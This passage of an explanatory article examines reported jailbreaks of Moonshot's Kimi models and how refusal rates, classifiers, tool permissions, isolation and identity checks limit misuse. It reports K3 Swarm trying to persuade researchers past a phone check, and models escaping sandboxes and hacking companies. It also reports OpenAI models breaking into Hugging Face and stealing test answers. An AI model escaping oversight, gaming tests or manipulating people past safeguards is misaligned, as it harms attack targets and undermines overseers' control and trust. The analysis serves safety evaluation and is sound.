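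Help with planning an assassination or a terrorist attack depends less on technical skill than on current facts, so an answer could be correct one week and useless the next. A search engine is also a better substitute for a chatbot here than in virology, because much of what a planner would want to know is public. But such a plan may require no specialist skill, so the Active Site results are little reason for reassurance. Researchers have also studied this kind of help less. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that studies pandemic risks, told Transformer that the operational side of biological weapons is less well understood than the laboratory side.

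An electronic attack on aircraft would raise the same questions as malware, while a physical attack would require a weapon. Anthropic described a group in Yemen that used Claude to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group later tested a guided rocket, but the test appears to have failed, so software help from a capable model was not enough, at least on that occasion.

### How to find out for Kimi

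Specialists could answer most of the open questions about Kimi without publishing any of what it wrote. Mindgard would give them its transcripts in confidence, including the failed attempts, because the worst answers alone would make Kimi look more capable than it is. UK AISI and CAISI would be well placed to run the review, since they have already tested K3 and are independent of Mindgard and Moonshot.

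The specialists would also need other people's answers to compare with Kimi's. Novices and people with relevant training could work on the same requests for a fixed time using only a search engine. Graders would then score both sets of answers without knowing which came from Kimi, judging how accurate and complete each answer was and whether its mistakes would stop a beginner, an expert or both. If Kimi's answers scored no higher than the search-only ones, they would offer little help beyond what a search engine provides. If they scored much higher and the mistakes were minor, that would be evidence of a far more serious danger than Mindgard has proved so far.

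Each category would need its own graders. Security researchers could run any malware on an isolated machine. People who protect public places or officials could check whether the facts in a plan were correct when Kimi gave it. Scientists with the right clearance would have to grade the answers on biological weapons and sarin by reading alone, since nobody could responsibly test the instructions.

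To fully settle whether a novice could act on the biological advice, researchers would need to run another laboratory trial with harmless substitutes, this time using Kimi, and with enough participants to detect a moderate effect even if most of them fail. The Active Site trial took eight weeks and 153 people and was still too small. It would make sense to grade the transcripts first, because if the graders found errors that no beginner could recover from, there would be much less reason to run a trial on those answers.

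## What does it add that Kimi can search, run code and act?

A chatbot with no tools can only write, so if its safeguards fail, the user gets a harmful answer but still has to do everything else alone. An agent might do some of that work by looking up current facts, writing and running a program, or opening an account on a website. A failed safeguard can therefore lead to more harm with an agent. But there are also more places to stop it, because each of those actions depends on something outside the model.

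### Where to stop an agent

A model can reach the web or a computer only by writing a request to use a tool. Ordinary software carries out the request and sends back the result. Whoever runs the agent controls that software and can program it to block some requests. A jailbreak changes what the model writes, but not the rules in that software.

| What the agent does | What could stop it | Who controls the check |
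|---|---|---|
| Writes an answer | Trained refusal, or a classifier that blocks the text | The developer, and whoever runs the model |
| Searches for current facts | Tool permissions, which limit the tools an agent may use and how | Whoever runs the agent |
| Runs code | Isolation and monitoring of the computer | Whoever runs the computer |
| Opens or uses an account | Identity checks | The website or service |

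Trained refusal is the most valuable of these checks when it works, because a model that declines a harmful request never starts the search or the program. It is also the check that a jailbreak attacks directly. The others can still work after it fails, though each covers less. For example, a company might use tool permissions to let its agent read web pages but not send messages, or to require the user's approval before the agent spends money.

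Isolation limits what a program can reach if it turns out to be harmful. Monitoring means recording what the agent does and ending the session if something looks wrong. It works best when it covers the whole task, since a single step may look harmless on its own.

Anyone who runs a downloaded copy of K2.6 or K3 sets its tool permissions and decides whether to isolate or monitor the computer. But a website can still require proof of identity, no matter who owns the computer the agent runs on.

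A developer can also make the model worse at a dangerous task. Moonshot did this with K3.1 Pro, released after Mindgard's tests, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). The company removed cyber-related data from the model's training material and practice tasks, while keeping its general coding skills. A jailbreak cannot bring out a skill the model doesn't have, and the limit remains when people download the weights.

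### Attack planning with real-time data

Fox said, based on Garraghan's claims, that a user could make Kimi plan attacks with real-time data. The copy of the report that WFMD posted does not describe a specific session or give the source of the data.

The source of the current information matters because Kimi acted as an agent only if it searched the web itself. The researchers could have pasted the information in, or Kimi may have presented old or invented information as current, since language models sometimes make things up. A record of the session from Mindgard would show whether Kimi used a search tool. It would also show whether the researchers asked for live information or Kimi looked it up unprompted, which Fox left unclear.

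The Daily Mail reported an answer about the London Underground, which may come from the same test. That would fit, because conditions on a transport network change through the day. But Fox named no place, so the two reports could describe separate answers.

If Kimi did search, tool permissions would have been a poor way to stop the plan, because a query about train times looks the same whatever its purpose. An earlier refusal by the model, or a monitor that could read the whole conversation, would have had a better chance.

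### Running code with K2.6

Mindgard's warning about running code concerns K2.6. According to bdnews24.com, the firm believed that hackers could use a jailbroken K2.6 to run code on the model's computing infrastructure and connect to the internet, and might then launch cyberattacks from there. This was an inference about what attackers could do, and the warning describes no actual attack, including any requested by the researchers.

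Agents run code to analyse spreadsheets and build websites, and many useful tasks also need an internet connection. Running code is therefore not a failure in itself, and the danger depends on what else the code can reach.

Suppose Moonshot gives each user a temporary computer, cut off from other customers' files and from its own systems, with strict limits on outgoing connections. A jailbroken model could run hostile code there and do little damage. If the isolation were weak, the same code might reach other people's data or attack computers elsewhere. The victims would see an attack coming from Moonshot's machines and would need Moonshot's records to identify the attacker.

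Mindgard's warning is plausible, but its seriousness depends on how Moonshot has set up those computers, which Moonshot can check. The high refusal rate that Moonshot cited to Mindgard doesn't address the warning, which is about what happens after the model has agreed to a request.

When organisations run K2.6 on their own hardware, the risk depends on their precautions. A company that connected the model to its internal network without isolating it would be exposed even if Moonshot's service were secure.

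### The attempt to register an account

The clearest reported case of Kimi taking action involves K3 Swarm. According to the Daily Mail, it tried to register another account, ran into a phone verification check, and then tried to persuade the researchers to help.

Unlike the warning about K2.6, this is a report of something that happened, though like the other findings it relies on Mindgard's word. It is unclear whether the researchers had asked for another account. If they had, K3 Swarm was following instructions and needed help with a step it could not complete. If they had not, it chose the step on its own, which would be more worrying. The attempt at persuasion fits the second reading slightly better, since people who wanted the account would have needed less persuading. But they might have asked for the account as a test and then held back for safety.

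On either reading, the episode does not show that K3 Swarm had aims of its own. Moonshot designed its agent to change its plan and try again when a step fails, and asking a person for help is one way to do that. This persistence is useful for booking a hotel, but it also means that a jailbroken agent may keep trying after it hits an obstacle.

The model's own safeguards had failed, but the phone check still worked. Passing it required access to a phone, which the agent did not have, and a well-written argument could not replace that access. The check also did not have to detect a harmful purpose. Trained refusal is harder to get right because the model has to infer the user's intent, and a jailbreak can mislead it.

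The phone check had limits too. It blocked one action but did nothing about the harmful advice that Mindgard says it got from K3 Swarm. It is also a weaker barrier when the agent has a willing accomplice than when it works alone. Mindgard's researchers had no wish to cause harm, but a criminal might have given the agent the help it needed.

Even when a criminal does help, an identity check can leave a trail that leads investigators to a person. bdnews24.com reported that Garraghan and Alan Woodward, the Surrey professor who commented on the findings, called for more effort to identify and prosecute people who misuse AI. Doing so would be much harder if agents could open untraceable accounts.

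### Misuse and agents that act on their own

Most of what Mindgard reported was misuse, in which people deliberately manipulated a model and it did roughly what they wanted. An agent acting against the wishes of the person or company running it is a different problem, although news coverage often describes both as dangerous AI.

Criminals already misuse agents. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a financially motivated attacker who used a team of agents to compromise login details. Such agents carry out the attacker's plan, and the attacker has no reason to restrict them. The important checks are therefore the ones the attacker does not control, such as the developer's refusals and the targets' defences.

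Trained refusal may not stop an agent from acting against its operator's wishes, because there may be no harmful request to refuse. Isolating the agent and limiting its permissions in advance matter more.

Most of the known examples come from tests. Testers typically run models in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that blocks outside information so the model has to solve problems on its own, as DealStreetAsia's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment* explains. In August 2026 the American firm Frontier Security reported that K3 had left a sandbox developed by UK AISI, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026).

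The newspaper added that K3 did not try to break into other companies' websites, whereas models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had left test environments in the preceding weeks and hacked outside organisations. In September, Geller (2026) reported in *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies* that Google's models had done the same to three companies. Geller attributed these incidents to the same defects in test environments that had affected the other American developers. Better isolation might therefore have prevented them, regardless of the models' tendencies.

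An agent can also cause trouble without escaping. UK AISI described an incident in its own cyber testing that involved GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The institute said it had never before seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world "without specific prompting". But it had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full ability. The models had not broken out, so the issue was what access to allow. UK AISI found no clear sign of similar activity outside tests.

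None of these incidents confirms Mindgard's warning about K2.6. Frontier Security's finding concerns a different Kimi model in a different environment, and it doesn't show how well Moonshot isolates the computers in its own service. The joint study by UK AISI and CAISI doesn't show this either, because it measured K3's cyber ability.

The account registration is harder to classify because it may have involved both problems. Mindgard's researchers started the misuse by jailbreaking K3 Swarm, but if they had not asked for another account, the agent also took a step they had not chosen.

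### How coding agents change biological risk

Agents could also affect the risk of biological weapons, the first harm on Garraghan's list. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue this in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, written for GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. They start from an older division of the risk, in which chatbots could help novices by making biological knowledge easier to get, while specialised biology models could help experts design more dangerous organisms. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a well-known biology model, and most uses of such tools are beneficial.

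Coding agents blur that division. An agent can operate a specialised tool for someone who lacks the training to use it, and can help an expert test many more designs. Righetti and colleagues add that agents could help people weaken the safeguards built into biology models and could speed up the creation of new models for harmful purposes.

Righetti and colleagues tested the concern about safeguards in a small experiment. Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to weaken a safety measure in an openly available biology model. The work took a weekend and cost about $760. Claude Code never refused or asked what the work was for. The researchers think the resulting model poses little risk, because other public models already perform better on the relevant tasks.

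The experiment is a proof of concept and doesn't measure how much the agent helped. It had no comparison group, and Lukosiute could use published work that earlier researchers didn't have. Her engineering experience would also have given her an advantage over most people. The altered model improved on the data used to change it, but its smaller improvement on new data could have been due to chance.

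The lack of refusals still matters because a safeguard that screens for dangerous questions may miss dangerous software work. Mindgard had to jailbreak Kimi to get advice on biological weapons, whereas Claude Code handled Lukosiute's project as ordinary programming. Righetti and colleagues want developers to test whether their safeguards miss such work. Lukosiute's experiment used Claude, so it doesn't show whether K2.6 or K3 could do the same job. Press reports on Mindgard's findings describe Kimi giving advice on biological weapons, not operating biology tools.

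The strength of the argument depends partly on whether coding or data is the main obstacle to building harmful biology models. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million at 2021 prices, while collecting the protein data it relied on cost about $12 billion and took decades of scientific work. If harmful models need data that nobody has collected, even an excellent coding agent will be of little help. Righetti and colleagues think data may well be a strong limit, but they are unsure whether this will hold for every problem in biology.

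Someone who designs a better organism on a computer still has to make it in a laboratory. Most of the novices in the Active Site trial failed at the laboratory work even with AI advice, and a coding agent does not give its user laboratory skills. It may be more useful to someone who already has those skills but cannot program.

Righetti and colleagues recommend that developers of powerful biology models verify who their users are, that holders of especially dangerous data restrict access to it, and that governments require companies that make DNA to order to screen what customers request. Such screening doesn't rely on an AI model to refuse, so it could still stop an order after a successful jailbreak, much as the phone check stopped K3 Swarm's registration.

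## How can Kimi refuse most requests and still fail under manipulation?

Moonshot's and Mindgard's test results seem to contradict each other. In an email asking Mindgard for more details, Moonshot said the model had usually achieved "a high refusal rate for these types of requests" in its own tests. Yet Mindgard got harmful answers from two Kimi models. Moonshot shared part of the email with the BBC, whose report Albanian Daily News reposted.

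A *refusal rate* is the share of harmful requests in a given test that a model declines. It describes the model's average behavior, so a high rate can be accurate even if the model fails under manipulation. Someone determined to get a harmful answer looks for the exceptions.

### Averages and exceptions

Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 harmful requests. The model refuses all 990 that are asked plainly and answers all 10 that use jailbreaks. The developer can truthfully report a refusal rate of 99%, but the model would answer every request from a user who sends only jailbreaks like those 10. If half of the 1,000 requests had been jailbreaks, the same model would have scored 50%.

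Moonshot's claim therefore means little unless we know what its test included. The BBC's report gives no percentage and doesn't say whether Moonshot's evaluations included jailbreaks. It is also unclear which Kimi model the company meant. Moonshot's model card for K3 lists dozens of scores for coding, research and other abilities, but no refusal rate.

A bigger test would help only up to a point. If a model refused all of 1,000 randomly chosen requests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, because a model with that rate has about a 5% chance of refusing all 1,000. That limit applies only to the kind of requests in the test, and an attacker's requests are not a random sample, because the attacker keeps the ones that work.

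Moonshot's claim has some outside support. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on its own models, which are unrelated to Kimi K2, also includes safety results for Kimi K3. The evaluation had 88 tasks and 16,458 samples per model. K3 scored 0.975 for safety in conversations with several exchanges. That fits a model that usually declines harmful requests, but a high average on a fixed set of tasks can't rule out the kind of exception that Mindgard reported.

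### Why trained refusal can fail

Developers train a language model in stages. The first and longest is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. A model gets most of its knowledge at this stage, according to *K2-Horizon*. It usually learns to refuse later, when the developer trains it on examples of harmful requests and rewards it for declining them.

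A model trained to refuse becomes more likely to decline a request when it resembles those it learned to decline. It doesn't have a fixed list of rules to check requests against, as ordinary software can. Developers can't include every way of making a harmful request in the training, so the model has to generalise from the examples it has seen. It often does this well, which is why refusal rates can be high, but when it generalises badly, it treats a harmful request as acceptable.

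Refusal training also leaves most of a model's knowledge in place, so a model that refuses to explain something may still be able to explain it if the refusal fails.

Developers could remove dangerous knowledge from a model, as Moonshot tried to do with some hacking skills in K3.1 Pro. This is harder in biology and chemistry, where dangerous knowledge overlaps with what doctors and researchers need. Developers could also train a model to refuse more often, but it would then refuse more people who have good reasons to ask.

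Moonshot AI's model card for K3 shows how refusals can lower a model's coding score, even when its safeguards work as the developer intended. One of the company's in-house coding tests has 80 tasks, some related to cybersecurity and safety. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused one task and went to a fallback on 13 others, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10. Moonshot gave no refusal count for K3. If K3 refused nothing, that would have helped its coding score, but it would not be reassuring about its safeguards.

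### The gap in Kimi K3.1 Pro

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested a later Kimi model, K3.1 Pro, on requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*). The model gave harmful help 0.3% of the time when asked directly and up to 99.4% of the time when manipulated.

At those rates, the same model would give about 3 harmful answers per 1,000 requests when asked directly and up to 994 under manipulation. A developer that tested only direct requests could truthfully report a refusal rate of 99.7%.

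"Up to 99.4%" refers to the highest result, not an average over everything FAR.AI tried. The figures measure how often the model gave harmful help, which is different from uplift.

K3.1 Pro is a different model from the ones Mindgard tested, so FAR.AI's result cannot confirm Mindgard's. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the model as having the same base as K3 and differing mainly in its post-training, the later stages in which developers normally teach a model to refuse. Mindgard's newer target was K3 Swarm, which works with sub-agents, and FAR.AI's figures don't show how that affects refusals.

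FAR.AI's result shows that Moonshot and Mindgard could both be right, since a gap this wide has now appeared in a model from the same company, built on the same base. The gap is not unique to Kimi either. In May, FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* reported a success rate of 98–100% for its attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another Chinese model.

### What the British and American governments found

UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of K3 on 23 July 2026, four days before Mindgard first wrote to Moonshot. They mainly tested how good K3 was at hacking, but they also reported whether its safeguards hindered it.

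Carnegie Mellon University developed ExploitBench, the test on 41 known weaknesses in Chrome. It gives credit for progress towards a working attack, so K3 could score 32% without ever running code of its choice. The simulated company network had about 20 machines. K3 started with access to it and could use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

The table compares K3 with the leading American models and with GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model for hacking as of June. The American score on ExploitBench comes from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, and the other figures come from the assessment. A dash means the assessment's text gives no figure.

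| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76.2% |
| Weaknesses where the model ran code of its choice | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in the 32-step network attack | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, which is worrying even though it was clearly behind the best models. Four closed models had completed it in earlier tests, and the most capable of them did so in six or seven attempts out of ten. The two institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The simulation was easier than a real attack in some respects, since it had a route to the goal deliberately built in and no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms.

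The results were preliminary. K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests the institutes could run. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability is less certain than those for the other models because it uses only ExploitBench.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this, and the institutes mention no jailbreak. K3 may therefore have had little or no working safeguard against these tasks, which would be a simpler weakness than the one Mindgard described. One possible reason is that the tasks overlap with legitimate security research.

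This also limits what Moonshot's statement can show. "These types of requests" presumably meant subjects such as biological weapons and assassinations, and a high refusal rate for those would not show how often Kimi refuses hacking requests. If Moonshot meant an average across many subjects, near-perfect refusal rates on some could hide low rates on others.

The assessment cannot show whether American safeguards would have done better. The institutes tested the closed American models with their system-level safeguards turned off to measure the models' full ability. The public versions have those safeguards on. The figures in the table therefore compare only the models' skill at hacking.

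### The missing measurements

Red-teamers often report an *attack success rate*, the share of their attacks that produced the harmful behaviour they wanted. It can be calculated from the refusal rate only if both describe the same test.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers often compare success rates that measure different things. It likens this to wrongly concluding that a new medical treatment is better because more patients were alive after two years than were alive after three years on the old one. The same mistake can arise with jailbreaks when two tests use different requests, define success differently or combine repeated attempts differently. Even when the definitions match, the grading may be unreliable.

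Press accounts of Mindgard's findings omit four measurements needed to compare them with Moonshot's refusal rate. The first is the number of attempts. Five harmful answers in 10 attempts would suggest a much weaker safeguard than five in 5,000. How Mindgard counted repeated attempts at the same request also matters. If a model failed 1% of the time and each attempt were independent, 100 attempts would produce at least one failure about 63% of the time. A tester could correctly report either a 1% failure rate per attempt or a 63% chance of at least one failure in 100 attempts.

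The accounts also don't give a success rate for each category. Garraghan listed six kinds of harm, but Kimi may have failed constantly on one and only once on another. The government tests suggest this is a real possibility, since K3 attempted offensive hacking in them without any reported jailbreak. If malware was just as easy to get, including it in an overall success rate would make Kimi's safeguards against biological weapons look worse than they were.

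The result also depends on who decided that an answer counted as harmful, and by what standard. A lenient grader might count any reply that didn't open with a refusal, even a useless one, while a strict grader might require correct and specific instructions. Chouldechova and colleagues stress that a grader only approximates the standard researchers care about, often poorly.

Companies can publish this sort of information without explaining how to defeat a safeguard. For example, *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how a Korean model's developers tested it with 224 adversarial prompts in five areas of harm. They used another company's model, GPT-5, to grade every response by the same criteria, and reported that 12.1% of the prompts, or about 27, succeeded. They also reported that the rate was higher when the model reasoned at length before answering. Readers can tell from these details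 what the rate measures, though they may still doubt the automated grader.

The last missing measurement is how much money, time and skill the jailbreak took. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) tested four leading models under the same conditions and estimated that jailbreaking one reliably would cost an attacker from under $300 to more than $14,000, depending on the model. A success rate alone would miss that difference, and a safeguard that eventually fails can still deter people with little money or patience. The BBC noted that jailbreaks can take a lot of time and determination, but did not report how much of either Mindgard needed. Far fewer people could repeat a jailbreak that took a team of specialists several weeks than one that took a single person an afternoon.

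## Do other companies' models have the same weakness?

Garraghan told Fox News that he had seen the same problems in American models, and he blamed "a fundamental flaw in the technology". He could be right, but Mindgard's findings could also have a narrower explanation. Moonshot may have protected Kimi badly, in which case rivals' models should resist manipulation much better. Or the weakness may be due to open weights, in which case closed models from any country should do better. If Garraghan is right, even closed models from the richest American companies should be vulnerable.

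### When people simply ask

Kimi was one of 27 models in a pilot test described in Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026). The organisation asked the models nearly 2,500 questions based on real terrorist activity and graded one answer to each. It used no jailbreaks, asked no follow-up questions and did not try again after a refusal. Four of the models were closed and 23 were open-weight.

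The models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of cases they began with a refusal but then supplied the material anyway, which a careless grader could count as a refusal. About a third of all answers gave a would-be attacker useful help that a web search wouldn't easily find. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third in some other categories, so developers seem to have concentrated on the most recognisable threats.

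Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest in Tech Against Terrorism's test, with the Chinese model MiniMax close behind. Two models from the French company Mistral ranked lowest, along with two models whose safeguards had been deliberately removed. Kimi and OpenAI's GPT were in neither group, so they ranked somewhere in between. The results were published on 1 July, two weeks before K3 came out, so the Kimi tested was an earlier version.

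If the questions were evenly divided, each model answered about 90. Chance could then move a model's score by around ten percentage points in either direction, so only large gaps between models mean much. Still, the ranking doesn't fit the idea that open weights or Chinese development explains the weakness, since an open-weight model and a Chinese one were both near the top.

Kimi has also done well on standard safety tests. Ubicloud, a cloud computing company, compared Claude with three open-weight models: Kimi K2.6, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Kimi's overall score was almost the same as Claude's. Claude, Kimi and Nemotron each refused 96–99% of the requests in HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful prompts, and a published set of jailbreaks worked on none of them. DeepSeek did worse.

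Yet K2.6 is one of the two models Mindgard jailbroke. Developers can train a model to resist jailbreaks that are already public, so a perfect score against old jailbreaks is weak evidence that a model will resist new ones. Ubicloud itself warned that a buyer who looked only at these familiar tests would conclude that the leading open-weight models were about as safe as the closed one.

The table shows how much American companies' scores differed in 2025 on two of the safety tests listed in *Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025). The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, published that list and collected the results in November. SimpleSafetyTests consists of plainly worded dangerous requests, and HarmBench is harder. A score of 1 is the safest possible.

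| Model | Developer | Weights | SimpleSafetyTests | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI (US) | Closed | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic (US) | Closed | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta (US) | Open | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google (US) | Closed | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek (China) | Open | 0.98 | 0.47 |
| Grok-4 | xAI (US) | Closed | 0.92 | 0.40 |

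The models scored about the same on the easy test. On HarmBench, Google's closed model did no better than Meta's open one, and xAI's closed model did worse than DeepSeek's. All these companies have released newer models since, so the scores don't show which is safest today.

### When someone attacks the safeguards

*FORTRESS* (2025), a test of requests that threaten national security or public safety, found a similar spread. It scored the risk in each model's answers from 0 (safest) to 100. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 14, OpenAI's o1 about 22, Gemini 2.5 Pro 66 and DeepSeek-R1 78. The gap between Claude and Gemini, both American models, was more than four times the gap between Gemini and DeepSeek, a Chinese model.

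The researchers also paired each harmful request with a harmless version to test whether the models refused too much. Claude was again the most cautious, with an over-refusal score of 21.8, compared with 1.4 for Gemini and 0.06 for DeepSeek. Some of the difference in safety therefore came from developers' choices about how many legitimate users to turn away. But o1 came close to Claude's level of safety with an over-refusal score of only 5.2, so a developer could make a model much safer than Gemini without refusing as many harmless requests as Claude did.

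NBC News reported in October 2025 that it had jailbroken several OpenAI models into giving weapons instructions. The attack worked almost every time on OpenAI's two open-weight models and about half the time on GPT-5-mini, but the flagship GPT-5 refused. The report is now mostly of historical interest, but it showed early on that one American company could offer some models with strong safeguards and others with weak ones at the same time.

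FAR.AI ran a newer test in July 2026 for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. It used several hundred thousand prompts to try the same attacks on four closed American models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI was looking for what it calls universal jailbreaks, which work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject such as chemical or cyber attacks. An attacker can reuse a universal jailbreak, so it is much more dangerous than a single lucky success.

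FAR.AI found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weaker models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It estimated that finding a universal one would cost an attacker $58 for Grok and under $300 for Gemini. It found none for GPT-5.6 Sol or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and estimated that an attacker using its tools would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find one.

These figures assume an attacker who makes little effort. FAR.AI found that for some models, an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. It also held back some of its attacks, so the two strongest models passed a demanding test but did not face every attack it had. Their results do not rule out an occasional harmful answer, because a jailbreak had to work on most requests to count as universal.

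Two of the four models therefore had much the same weakness that Mindgard reported in Kimi, even though both were closed and American. Dance's *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* also described conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. These findings make Garraghan's remark about American models easy to believe.

Chinese open-weight models have done very badly under attack. *Security Stress Test*, by FAR.AI, reported that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct harmful request but attacks succeeded 98–100% of the time. FAR.AI tested the model on DeepSeek's own service, so hosting a model does not protect it unless the host adds effective safeguards. FAR.AI later found nearly identical results for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

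These tests can't precisely rank Kimi against the American models, because FAR.AI measured cost in one test and success rates in the others, and didn't use the same attacks throughout. But its definition of a universal jailbreak means that Grok and Gemini gave harmful help on more than three quarters of requests under at least some attacks, a failure similar in scale to DeepSeek's and Kimi's.

### What a company can add around its model

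When a company hosts a model, every request and answer passes through its computers, so it can run classifiers on both. Checking the answers is useful because an innocent-looking request can produce an answer that looks harmful. An attacker then has to get past both the model's training and a separate system used only to detect dangerous content.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a jailbreak gets past a model's trained refusals 50% of the time and a classifier misses 4% of the harmful answers. If the two fail independently, adding the classifier cuts the jailbreak's success rate from 50% to 2%. In practice, an attack that fools one may be more likely to fool the other, which would make the rate higher than 2%.

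Anthropic published a test of this kind in early 2025. A large set of computer-generated jailbreaks succeeded against one of its Claude models 86% of the time without classifiers and 4.4% with them. The model was the same in both cases, so the improvement must have come from the classifiers. However, Anthropic was testing its own product, and a few participants still got through in a public challenge soon afterwards.

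FAR.AI's 2026 results come from outside the companies and cover newer models, but they measure all of a model's safeguards together, so they can't separate the effect of classifiers from that of better refusal training. FAR.AI credits the strongest results to more than a year of steady investment in layered defences, including filters on inputs and outputs and monitors that read a model's reasoning before it answers.

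Monitoring can also cover an account's activity over time. Someone looking for a jailbreak usually fails many times first, and each failure gives the company another chance to notice. The company can then investigate and ban the account, as Anthropic did in the biological cases it disclosed in September. According to The New York Times, the same report covered users suspected of links to the Chinese and Iranian governments. A ban often comes after the user has received some help, and a banned user may move to another service.

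The weakest models matter so much because attackers can easily switch to them. FAR.AI argues that if one model refuses an attacker, they will probably try several others. Anthropic's and OpenAI's stronger safeguards protect the public less if an equally capable model elsewhere costs $58 to jailbreak.

### What changes when anyone can download the model

CBS News published *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* on the same day as the Fox report. The headline's claim about oversight is stronger than its claim about vulnerability, because a person who downloads a model gets its trained refusals but not the developer's classifiers, monitoring or account bans, which work only on the developer's own service.

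*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), an independent audit, tested K3 through Moonshot's own service, which had an active filter, and through another company that hosted the official weights without one. The audit can't isolate the filter's effect, because K3 also reasoned before answering in Moonshot's service but not at the other host. But it confirms that within weeks of K3's release, people could use the same model with or without a filter. Any host can add its own classifiers, but nothing in the weights requires it to.

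The trained refusals can also be removed. They are a pattern in the model's parameters, just like its ability to write French or Python, so anyone who has the parameters can train the model further to stop refusing. The model keeps most of its knowledge, although it can become less capable in other ways.

In Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, two models that other people had modified to remove their refusals complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Overall, the 27 models in the pilot refused most requests. Two models are a small sample, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference from the rest.

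If Anthropic discovers a weakness in Claude, it can change the model or a classifier for everyone at once. A developer of open weights can publish a safer version but can't recall earlier copies. Those will still work, and the people most interested in misusing them have no reason to upgrade.

K3's size gives it some protection for now that smaller models lack, since few people have a data centre. It protects much less against a company or criminal group that can rent one. Such a group could also remove the model's safeguards and sell access to people who have no hardware.

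These are serious concerns about Kimi, but they don't explain Mindgard's findings on K3 Swarm, which the firm almost certainly jailbroke through Moonshot's own service.

### The case for open weights

Alan Woodward, the Surrey professor the BBC interviewed, gave an example of a Chinese open model helping an American company. In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, which runs a large online library of AI models and data. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) reports that the agents carried out tens of thousands of automated actions. After the safeguards on American models got in the way of its defence, Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to detect the attack and work out how far it had gone.

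Those safeguards were difficult to design well because someone studying an attack has to show a model hostile code and ask what it does, which can look very much like planning an attack. A safeguard that stops most criminals may also stop the victim, who has little time to contest a refusal. Defenders using an open-weight model can decide what it may discuss and keep sensitive records on their own computers.

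The attackers turned out to be American models. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model had broken into Hugging Face, according to Sherman's *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (2026). Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) reports that they did so during an internal OpenAI test and stole the answers to it. GPT-5.6 Sol is also one of the two models for which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, so a model can be good at resisting misuse by outsiders and still do something its developer never wanted.

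Lawfare used the incident to argue that open-weight models fill a gap that the leading American companies have left. Chatham House pointed to cost as another part of that gap, arguing that a British ban on Chinese open-weight models would most hurt firms that can't afford the big American companies' fees. It cited Andreessen Horowitz's estimate that about 80% of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones. Andreessen Horowitz invests in technology companies, but even a much lower figure would mean that many businesses had a lot to lose from a ban.

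Open weights also let independent researchers examine a model without the developer's permission. Researchers can study why its refusals fail, repeat one another's tests on the same version and try better safeguards. With a closed model, the company decides how much access they get and can change the model during a study.

Hugging Face's experience is a good argument that defenders need capable models that will help them, but a weaker one for giving everyone the weights, because a company could offer trusted defenders a less restricted version of a closed model. The company would have to vet defenders before an emergency, and some might not want to depend on a foreign supplier's approval. Open weights avoid the wait for approval, but they give attackers the same freedom, and nobody can withdraw the weights if the model turns out to be more dangerous than its developer thought.

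Tech Against Terrorism would prefer better testing before release and more attention to how stripped models circulate, and it does not want a ban despite its results. This approach fits the evidence better than treating all open-weight models alike, because Falcon3 did about as well as Claude in the pilot, while stripped models did far worse than almost everything else.

### How well each explanation holds up

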